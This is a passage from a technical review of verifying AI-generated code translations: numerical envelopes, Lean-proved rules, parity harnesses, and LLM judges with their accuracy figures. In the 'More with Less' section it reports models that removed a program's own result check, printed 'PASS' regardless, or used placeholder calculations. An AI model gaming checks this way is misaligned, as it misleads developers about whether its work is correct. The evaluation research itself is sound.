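| Cloud water (kg/kg) | 5.7 × 10^-17 | 2.9 × 10^-17 | 0.51 |
| Rain water (kg/kg) | 3.3 × 10^-17 | 2.1 × 10^-17 | 0.64 |
| Precipitation rate (m/s) | 1.4 × 10^-19 | 1.1 × 10^-19 | 0.79 |
| Relative humidity (%) | 9.8 × 10^-13 | 4.1 × 10^-13 | 0.42 |

All the ratios are below 1, so every translation passed. At temperatures between 256 and 512, where neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 5.7 × 10^-14 apart, the worst translation was off by a single step in the last binary digit. The envelope for relative humidity is about seven million times as large as the one for precipitation, so one absolute tolerance would not suit both.

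The rule is slightly more lenient than it looks, because it compares the translation with one Fortran build but allows a difference as large as the largest between any two builds. If the reference build lies midway between the extremes, a translation could be twice as far from it as any other build and still pass, though this hardly matters at this scale.

#### What the ratios cover

The ratios describe the translations after repair, so they don't measure how often a model's first attempt was correct. When a check failed, the agent could revise the code up to five times, and all the checks restarted after each revision. Qwen wrote only the first version and Claude Code made any repairs, so Qwen's result doesn't measure what it could have achieved alone.

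The results also cover only one call of one cloud scheme, with one set of inputs. The comparison gives no evidence about branches of the code that no input reaches, however many builds the envelope includes. Over many time steps, rounding differences would grow in both the Fortran and the JAX programs, so a longer run would need a new envelope. A single call can't reveal an error that builds up slowly, like the wrong constant in the ocean model.

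Linck and colleagues are now testing LAFT on larger schemes, which have more branches. A value close to a threshold could then fall on different sides of it in different builds. The envelope for that variable might become so wide that it would accept real errors elsewhere in the grid. Uninitialised memory in the source program could have the same effect. The Kessler envelopes are so narrow that neither problem seems to have affected this test.

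A correct translation can still be too slow to use. Qwen's version passed the numerical comparison but processed the columns one after another. With 10,000 columns, it took 6.3 seconds on a GPU, while the original Fortran took 0.5 seconds on one CPU core and Gemini's version took 0.003 seconds on a GPU.

### Proved translation rules in ForTress

LAFT checks a finished translation on one set of inputs. In *ForTress*, also from October 2026, Dai, Liu and colleagues translate Fortran into Python and try to rule out some errors for all inputs by proving that the translation rules are correct.

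One of their examples is `ANINT`, Fortran's function for rounding to a whole number. It rounds halves away from zero, while NumPy's `np.round` rounds them to the nearest even number. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes used `math.floor(x + 0.5)` instead, which rounds negative halves toward zero. The last column is calculated from that formula.

| x | `ANINT(x)` | `np.round(x)` | `math.floor(x + 0.5)` |
|---|---|---|---|
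| 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for simulating materials, the wrong rounding changed three values in a calculation from −4 to 4. Newer models still often make this mistake. Dai and colleagues had two models translate 50 short pieces of code that used this rounding function or a similar one. Over six runs each, Opus 4.6 mistranslated an average of 46.5 of the 50 pieces, and Opus 5.5 mistranslated 34.5.

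#### How ForTress makes and checks a rule

1. A model proposes a rule for translating a Fortran construct, along with the conditions under which the rule applies.
2. An ordinary program applies the rules, so the same Fortran code always becomes the same Python code. When no rule fits, ForTress has the model write a new one.
3. ForTress runs both programs and compares their values at the start and end of each procedure, which helps to locate the first difference.
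4. For some rules, a model writes a precise statement of what the rule should preserve and tries to prove it. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepts or rejects the attempt.

If a rule is wrong, the model can prove that it fails. For the `np.round` rule, it used 2.5 as a counterexample. It then wrote a repaired rule, and Lean accepted a proof that the new rule matches `ANINT` for every real number.

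Another counterexample exposed an error in integer powers. Fortran calculates 2 to the power of −1 as 0 when both numbers are integers, while Python gives 0.5. Opus 5.5 kept making this mistake when it translated directly, even with feedback from running the code. A test can reveal the error only if it includes a negative exponent.

Models also wrote the descriptions of Fortran and Python on which the proofs depend, so an error in them could make a proof meaningless. People therefore check those descriptions and compare each statement with the rule it is supposed to describe. Dai and colleagues estimate that this took about one person-week.

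#### Comparison with direct translation

Dai and colleagues tested ForTress on 17 benchmarks from 15 scientific programs. It translated 1,015 of the 1,021 procedures that the benchmarks used. The translated code's outputs matched the Fortran results bit for bit on all 17 benchmarks, though two needed controlled starting values in memory.

For comparison, Opus 5.5 translated the same programs directly. It received the same kind of execution feedback and could make repairs without a token limit, but it had no reusable rules, proofs or expert checks. Its translations matched the original Fortran on 13 benchmarks, failed on two, and gave no reliable result on the other two.

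ForTress was therefore clearly better, but the proofs may not be the reason. The failures that Dai and colleagues could explain came from the way the Fortran compiler calculates some mathematical functions. One result differed by 18 steps between neighbouring floating-point numbers, which is at most about four parts in 10^15 for a 64-bit number or two parts in a million for a 32-bit one. The proofs use exact arithmetic, so they can't detect these differences. The fixed rules and the helper functions that imitate the compiler are a more likely reason for ForTress's better results. Dai and colleagues could have separated the two effects by testing the rules without the proofs, but they only estimated the cost of that version.

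The strict standard also makes direct translation look worse, because some of the rounding differences it counts as failures might have passed under a standard like LAFT's. Like LAFT's, the ForTress results were measured after repair, on the same programs used to develop the rules, so they don't show how well ForTress would translate an unfamiliar program.

Using the models cost $960 for ForTress and $1,721 for direct translation. ForTress cost less because it reuses rules. For 14 of the 15 programs, more than 90% of the rules came from other programs. The dollar figures leave out some development costs, so they don't show the saving for a whole migration.

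#### Uninitialised reads in CARMA and RRTMG

Two benchmarks had no reliable result for direct translation: CARMA, which simulates airborne particles, and RRTMG, which calculates how radiation passes through the atmosphere. Both original programs read some array elements before assigning them a value. Opus 5.5 did not identify this problem and could not tell whether the translation or the original was at fault.

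Dai and colleagues traced the mismatches to uninitialised memory by controlling what memory contained at the start of each run. In ordinary runs, the translation of CARMA matched the original Fortran on 25 of 27 tests. Six tests depended on uninitialised memory, and all six matched when both programs started with their reserved memory set to zero. In RRTMG, the only mismatch was in one of the 14 longwave radiation tests, and the same change resolved it.

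Filling memory with zeros makes the comparison fair, but zero may not be the right value. If the physics requires a different value, both programs give the same wrong answer. The developers of the source program have to decide what the value should be. The CARMA results also suggest that agreement can be a coincidence, because four of the six affected tests apparently matched even in ordinary runs.

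#### What a proof leaves open

Dai and colleagues divided the rules into 188 cases to check. They proved 121 of these, 41 of them only under extra conditions. Another 25 cases involve behaviour that their Lean model does not cover or that depends on outside guarantees, and 42 are unfinished.

The extra conditions can matter. In Fortran, `a(1:-1)` selects nothing because the end comes before the start. In Python, a negative end position counts from the end of the array, so a similar expression can select nearly all of it. The proof for this rule assumes that the positions lie inside the array, so something else has to guarantee that they do.

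The Lean model treats numbers as exact, so it can't distinguish calculations that differ only in rounding. For example, `x**2` and `x*x` are equal in exact arithmetic, but Python's power function may round differently from the multiplication that the Fortran compiler uses. ForTress therefore translates this square as a multiplication, but the researchers had to run the translated code to confirm that the digits match. Like the proofs in verified lifting, these proofs can rule out wrong formulas but not every numerical difference.

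ForTress has proofs that cover a complete small loop and some combinations of rules, but not the large scientific programs in the benchmarks. Those programs still need differential testing, because proving individual rules correct doesn't prove that a whole program is correct.

### Mistral's parity harness

A company can also build a numerical comparison for code that has no tests. In September 2026, Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* described how the AI company moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The code simulates fluid flow in an underground reservoir. Because Mistral was reporting on its own project, the report is better evidence that the method is practical than that the resulting code is free of errors.

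Mistral built its comparison tools, which it calls a parity harness, before it let agents translate the code. New Fortran routines save the state of the program at chosen points, and a test framework loads these values into the C++ version and compares the results. The customer's engineers chose the important intermediate values. In one example, the Fortran program saved a gas density of 42.71834, and the C++ module had to reproduce it.

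Intermediate values help to locate errors, but they cover only the conditions in the saved run. Mistral's simplified code example shows how this could matter. As printed, the Fortran routine calculates the gas density in every cell from the same row of a table, while the C++ function looks up a row for each cell's pressure. The two snippets therefore don't always give the same result, although the real programs may well agree.

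Suppose the first row of the table gives a density of 10 at a pressure of 100 and an increase of 0.2 per unit of pressure. The second row gives 30 at a pressure of 200 and an increase of 0.1. For a cell at 150, both versions use the first row and get 20. For a cell at 250, the C++ version would use the second row and get 35. The Fortran version would still use the first row if the program had selected it, and would get 40. If every cell in the saved run had a pressure between 100 and 200, the comparison would not show this difference.

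In its first attempt, Mistral gave each Fortran routine to a separate agent. After a week, the C++ code worked, but it kept Fortran's global variables and jumps between lines, so it was no easier to maintain. Koldunov and colleagues asked for a literal translation of their ocean model because small changes meant as improvements had ruined an earlier attempt. A literal translation makes differences from the original easier to trace. Mistral wanted a new structure, so it had to rely more on comparing values.

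In the second attempt, agents worked together to plan, write, test and review each module. The code was much better, but the agents sometimes got stuck on a bug after a few failed repairs. Mistral finally had a person run the coding, testing and reviewing agents one module at a time and step in when they got stuck.

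## Review by language models and by people

Reviewers can notice faults that no test covers. For example, one Go function counts the characters in a string, but its Rust translation uses `.len()`, which counts bytes. The translation passed the project's tests because they used only ASCII text, where every character takes one byte. An emoji can take four, so the two functions give different results for text that contains one. A model, or a person who knows both languages, can spot this without running the code. *MatchFixAgent* reports this case and describes a system that detected the error and confirmed it with a test.

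Reviewers can also judge whether code is readable, which tests do not measure. Java that reads like COBOL, nicknamed "JOBOL", may pass every test and still be as hard to maintain as the original.

| Reviewer | Can notice | Often overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the code and scores it | Changed logic, wrong library calls, clumsy code | Missing steps, errors that depend on the order of execution |
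| Agent that also writes and runs tests | The same faults, with a failing test as evidence | Whether an input can occur in real use |
| Human expert | The purpose of the code, which differences matter | Errors that show up only when the code runs |

### Models that only read the code

*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine models can tell whether two programs do the same thing. The programs were people's solutions, in C++, Java and Python, to 500 programming-contest problems. A pair counted as equivalent if both solutions passed all the contest's tests, and as not equivalent if only one did. The table shows results for four of the models on pairs whose two programs are in different languages.

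| Model | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81–85% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62–64% | 86–92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53–62% | 55–63% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 1–2% |

Mistral-7B accepted almost every translation. If 90% of a team's translations were correct, such a judge would be right about 90% of the time but miss nearly all the faulty ones, so a judge's accuracy should be reported separately for correct and faulty code.

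On average, o4-mini accepted 83% of the equivalent pairs and 9.5% of the non-equivalent ones. If 70% of translations are correct, review at these rates would reduce the share of wrong translations from 30% to about 5% of those accepted. It would also reject 17% of the correct translations.

o4-mini was much less reliable on harder problems. For pairs in the same language, it accepted 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs at the easiest of seven levels and 33.3% at the hardest. It accepted 83.0% of the equivalent pairs at the easiest level and 54.2% at the hardest. At the hardest-level rates, 21% of the accepted translations in the same example would be wrong.

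All nine models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may do better. The pairs are also independent solutions, whereas a translation usually follows the structure of its source program. Sun and colleagues examined 72 of o4-mini's persistent errors and attributed 17 to wrong labels. For example, a solution that failed only because it was too slow counted as non-equivalent even if its output would have been correct.

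Other studies compare judges with human scores. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), two people rated 150 translations from 1 to 5, and their scores had a correlation of 0.86. The best LLM judge had a correlation of 0.81 with the average human score, while the best text-similarity measure reached only 0.34, according to the survey *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025). The difference between 0.81 and 0.86 understates how far the judge was behind people, because the judge was compared with an average of two scores, which is less noisy than a single score. A third person who agreed with each rater as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.89 with that average. A high correlation with human scores does not show how many faults a judge finds.

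### IBM's checkers and judge

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, from July 2025, describes how IBM evaluates its own translator, watsonx Code Assistant for Z. The translator turns one COBOL paragraph at a time into a Java method. Several rule-based checkers and an LLM judge then examine the result:

- **Syntax checkers** look for empty output, endlessly repeated text and Java that a parser can't read.
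- **Variable and call checkers** look for a Java counterpart to every variable that the COBOL code reads or writes and every paragraph it calls.
- **A middleware checker** lines up the two programs' calls to databases and transaction systems, and reports any that are missing, added or different.
- **The LLM judge** reads both programs and gives a score from 1 to 7 with reasons. A 5 means minor errors, a 6 means equivalent but clumsy code, and a 7 means equivalent, concise and idiomatic code.

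The rules are precise but cover only part of a program's behaviour. A Java method that adds two variables where the COBOL code subtracts them would pass the variable checker, because the method reads and writes the same variables as the COBOL code, but the judge could catch the error.

IBM's worked example has three planted faults. The checkers found two of them, a wrong variable and a wrong argument in the call that aborts the program. The judge found only the third, a wrong exception type. It also described the faulty abort call as correct and reported a problem that did not exist. It gave the code a score of 5, which means a developer could fix it with minimal effort. Together, the checkers and the judge found all three faults, but one example can't show how often they would do so.

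IBM's engineers compared the judge's scores and reasons with those of human experts and revised the judge's instructions where the two differed, but they do not report how closely the judge agreed with the experts. They also tested whether it ranked better translations above worse ones. They did not compare it with tests of complete translated programs, because the translator was not yet good enough to make such tests useful.

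*Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's ranking test in more detail. Three Llama models with 70, 3 and 1 billion parameters translated 241 pieces of COBOL, and the researchers assumed that larger models would translate better. A judge's alignment score is the share of pairs of translations that it puts in the expected order, with ties counted as wrong. If a judge gives the three translations 7, 5 and 5, from the largest model to the smallest, it gets two of the three pairs right and scores 0.67.

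This test is easier than finding errors. A judge can tell that a very small model's translation is worse without finding any errors in the better one. The test also excluded 67 of its 241 cases because a larger Llama model's scores did not follow the expected order. The remaining 174 were therefore cases that this Llama model could already rank, and it was also one of the candidate judges.

IBM sells the translator, so it has a commercial interest in the published results. It also has good reason to find faults during development, and it appears to have used the system mainly for that. IBM claims that the system greatly reduced the need for expert review, but outsiders can't easily check this because many of the test programs are private.

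### A judge that reads program output

Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, used a judge to look for errors missed by a weak execution check. Their system and an older one, LASSI, translated 30 GPU kernels between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, another programming model for parallel C++ code. The execution check accepted any program that finished normally and did not print a failure message, so a program that printed only zeros could pass.

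The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received the source program and the translation's output. Its instructions were to reject programs that skipped the real work or produced no usable output, but to allow normal rounding differences. It also gave each verdict a confidence score. A score of 0.95 or more required explicit evidence in the output, such as a small measured error. Scores of 0.6 to 0.7 were for programs that ran but gave no such evidence, so the judge had to rely mainly on reading the code.

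Of the 999 translations, 70.1% passed the execution check and 58.4% also passed the judge. The judge thus rejected 117 translations, or one in six of those that the first check had accepted:

| Problem reported by the judge | Translations |
|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of a real calculation | 31 |
| Numerical error | 28 |
| The program's own check of its results removed or skipped | 25 |
| Wrong parameter | 12 |
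| Indexing or memory error | 9 |
| Random-number error | 4 |
| Kernel never ran | 2 |
| Other | 6 |

Many of these look like real silent errors. One translation printed "PASS" after the model had removed the comparison with the reference values. Another always used 0.3 for a parameter that the test had set to 0.001.

Shen and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with human reviewers or other independent labels, so the number of false alarms and errors it missed is unknown. They had run the source programs to get reference outputs, and a systematic comparison with these could have tested many of the judge's verdicts. The judge never accepted a translation that the first check had rejected, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it was instructed to treat failure messages and empty output as failures.

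The confidence scores need the same kind of test. Their median was 0.95, and only 57 were below 0.8. The researchers suggest that people inspect the least certain cases first, but this saves time only if the errors are concentrated there, and a judge can give a wrong verdict a high confidence score.

### MatchFixAgent

*MatchFixAgent* (September 2025) describes a system that uses tests to check suspected differences between a function and its translation. It divides the comparison into six parts: control flow, data flow, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling, and intended behaviour. A model normally writes a report on each part. An agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads the reports, writes and runs tests in both languages, and tries to repair the translation if it finds a difference. A final agent uses the reports and test results to decide whether the two functions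 are equivalent.

The system skips the model's control-flow analysis to save money if the two functions have similar enough structures. The structural comparison covers only features such as conditions and loops, so it can't distinguish `a > b` from `a < b`. The other analyses or the tests have to catch that error.

The researchers ran MatchFixAgent on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 open-source projects. The pairs came from four earlier studies, whose checks relied mainly on existing tests. MatchFixAgent gave a verdict for 99.2% of the pairs, and the earlier checks gave one for 71.6%. They disagreed on 428 (27.2%) of the 1,571 pairs for which both gave a verdict. Two of the researchers inspected 145 of these disagreements.

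| Source of the translations | Languages | Disagreements | MatchFixAgent right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | Go to Rust | 36.3% | 84.1% |
| AlphaTrans | Java to Python | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Skel | Python to JavaScript | 20.7% | 53.5% |
| RustRepoTrans | C, Java and Python to Rust | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| All | | 27.2% | 60.7% |

The earlier checks gave 88 wrong verdicts in this sample, 42 of them because the tests were inadequate. MatchFixAgent gave 57, 30 of them based on hallucinations (unfounded claims about the code). Seven others relied on inputs that can't occur in practice. For example, MatchFixAgent found a table of sentences for which a Go function returned 0 and its Rust translation returned 1, but the program never creates such a table.

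MatchFixAgent did worst on RustRepoTrans, where people had written the translations. These projects are more complex, and the Rust versions often differ from the original on purpose. In one case, the C function returned a copy of a value and the Rust function returned a read-only reference to it. MatchFixAgent labeled them not equivalent, although a developer would probably not care about the difference.

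The researchers, who were judging their own system, checked only pairs on which the two verdicts disagreed, so the 60.7% is not the system's overall accuracy. They inspected up to five disagreements of each kind per project, so small projects count for more in the sample than in the full set.

The six analyses seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers gave 1,091 undisputed pairs to the same coding agent without the rest of the system, its agreement with the accepted verdicts was 42.3% lower. If this means percentage points, the agent alone agreed about 58% of the time. Calling every pair equivalent would have scored 79%, because 862 of the pairs were equivalent. The comparison favours MatchFixAgent, however, because the researchers chose only pairs on which its verdict matched the earlier checks.

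MatchFixAgent repaired 134 of 265 faulty translations (50.6%), compared with 49 (18.5%) for the earlier systems. All 49 came from RustRepoTrans, because the other three systems made repairs during translation, and these were not reported separately. The comparison is fairer on RustRepoTrans alone, where MatchFixAgent repaired 38.8% and the earlier method repaired 28.8%.

### How well people review translations

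Measurements of human review are scarce, and nobody seems to have published how many planted faults experts find in translated code. The closest experiment is *Better Together?* (2022), in which 32 software engineers at one company translated two data structures from Java to Python. They translated one from scratch and received one or five translations of the other by TransCoder, an early neural translator. On average, 47% of the methods in these translations were correct. Each task lasted 30 minutes, deliberately too short to finish.

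The faulty translations still helped the engineers, who got 50.9% of the methods right with them and 31.4% without them. But they were not very good at correcting the translations, and their edits brought no net improvement in the share of correct methods. Seventeen of the 32 engineers ended with fewer errors per line than the best translation they had received, and nine ended with more than the worst one. Many participants never ran their code, though doing so would have exposed many of the errors.

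Engineers who had used Python in the past month were much more likely to improve the translation. This could be a problem for COBOL, because few people know both it and the target language well. Receiving five translations instead of one did not improve the results and made the work more frustrating.

The experiment measured both review and correction under time pressure, and counted missing documentation as an error. Current models also make fewer obvious mistakes than TransCoder, so the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

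Review also takes time. The eight people who labelled GPT-4's failed translations for Pan and colleagues needed about 24 minutes for each, even though they already knew the programs were wrong. *MatchFixAgent* averaged five minutes and $1.22 per pair of functions.

People often disagree as well. The two researchers who inspected MatchFixAgent's disputed verdicts initially disagreed on 18.6% of them and had to discuss those cases. In the railway-signalling experiment by Littlewood and colleagues, most readers missed a planted fault that most testers found. That code was not a translation, but people reading translated code probably miss similar faults.

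### The case against LLM judges, and the replies

One objection to LLM judges is that they favour code that looks right. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was more likely to accept two non-equivalent programs as equivalent if they had a similar structure. This is a particular risk in translation, since a line-by-line translation with one wrong operator looks almost exactly like a correct one. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce code from research papers, found that an LLM judge may also reject correct code because it differs from the reference solution. In that study, unit tests were the most accurate check, followed by people and then the LLM judge.

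A judge may also make the same mistake as the translator. A model that treats Python's `//` as always equivalent to Java's integer division could make this mistake in a translation and then approve it. It helps to use a different model as the judge, as Hou and Yang did for their Devito translations, but different models also make some of the same errors. Sun and colleagues took 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged and gave them to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models judged 19 correctly and both misjudged 24, though faulty labels may explain some of the 24.

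In *More with Less*, DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the judge and one of the three translators, but the results show no sign that it favoured its own translations. Among translations that had passed the execution check, it rejected 24% of its own, compared with 15% of GLM-5.2's and 11% of Kimi K2.7's. However, DeepSeek's translations may have contained more errors, and the judge could still have missed those that came from a shared misunderstanding.

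Judges can be inconsistent too. In three identical runs, o4-mini changed its answer for 18% of 900 pairs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that judges' answers also change with the wording of their instructions and the format of the task. Taking the majority answer from several runs reduces random errors but not mistakes that a model makes every time.

Letting the judge run code is a stronger remedy because anyone can repeat a failing test. But running code did not eliminate MatchFixAgent's hallucinations, and a passing test covers only the inputs it uses. People can also make the final decision, as in the security study by Chang and colleagues, where the judge only helped researchers review disputed cases. This keeps an expert responsible but takes more time.

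Planting errors in code can show which ones a language-model judge misses. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges that IBM used in production. The test used 100 new COBOL programs, generated from instructions rather than translated, that contained deliberate errors. The judges found about 45–63% of the errors. They often overlooked missing steps, such as a check that a file operation had succeeded, and errors in the order of operations, such as using a file before opening it. In translation, the source program could make missing steps easier to notice.

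The true detection rates may be lower than reported. The researchers estimated the total number of errors by combining those found by the judge with those found by a rule-based checker, so the total left out errors that both missed. Any false alarms from the judge would also have counted as errors it had found.

Adding the checker's warnings to the judges' instructions raised the best result to 74.1%. But with the warnings, the judges repeated only about 45–70% of the problems they had reported without them. Some of the missing reports may have been false alarms, but the warnings probably also drew the judges' attention away from real errors. A team that uses such warnings should also keep the results of a separate review without them.
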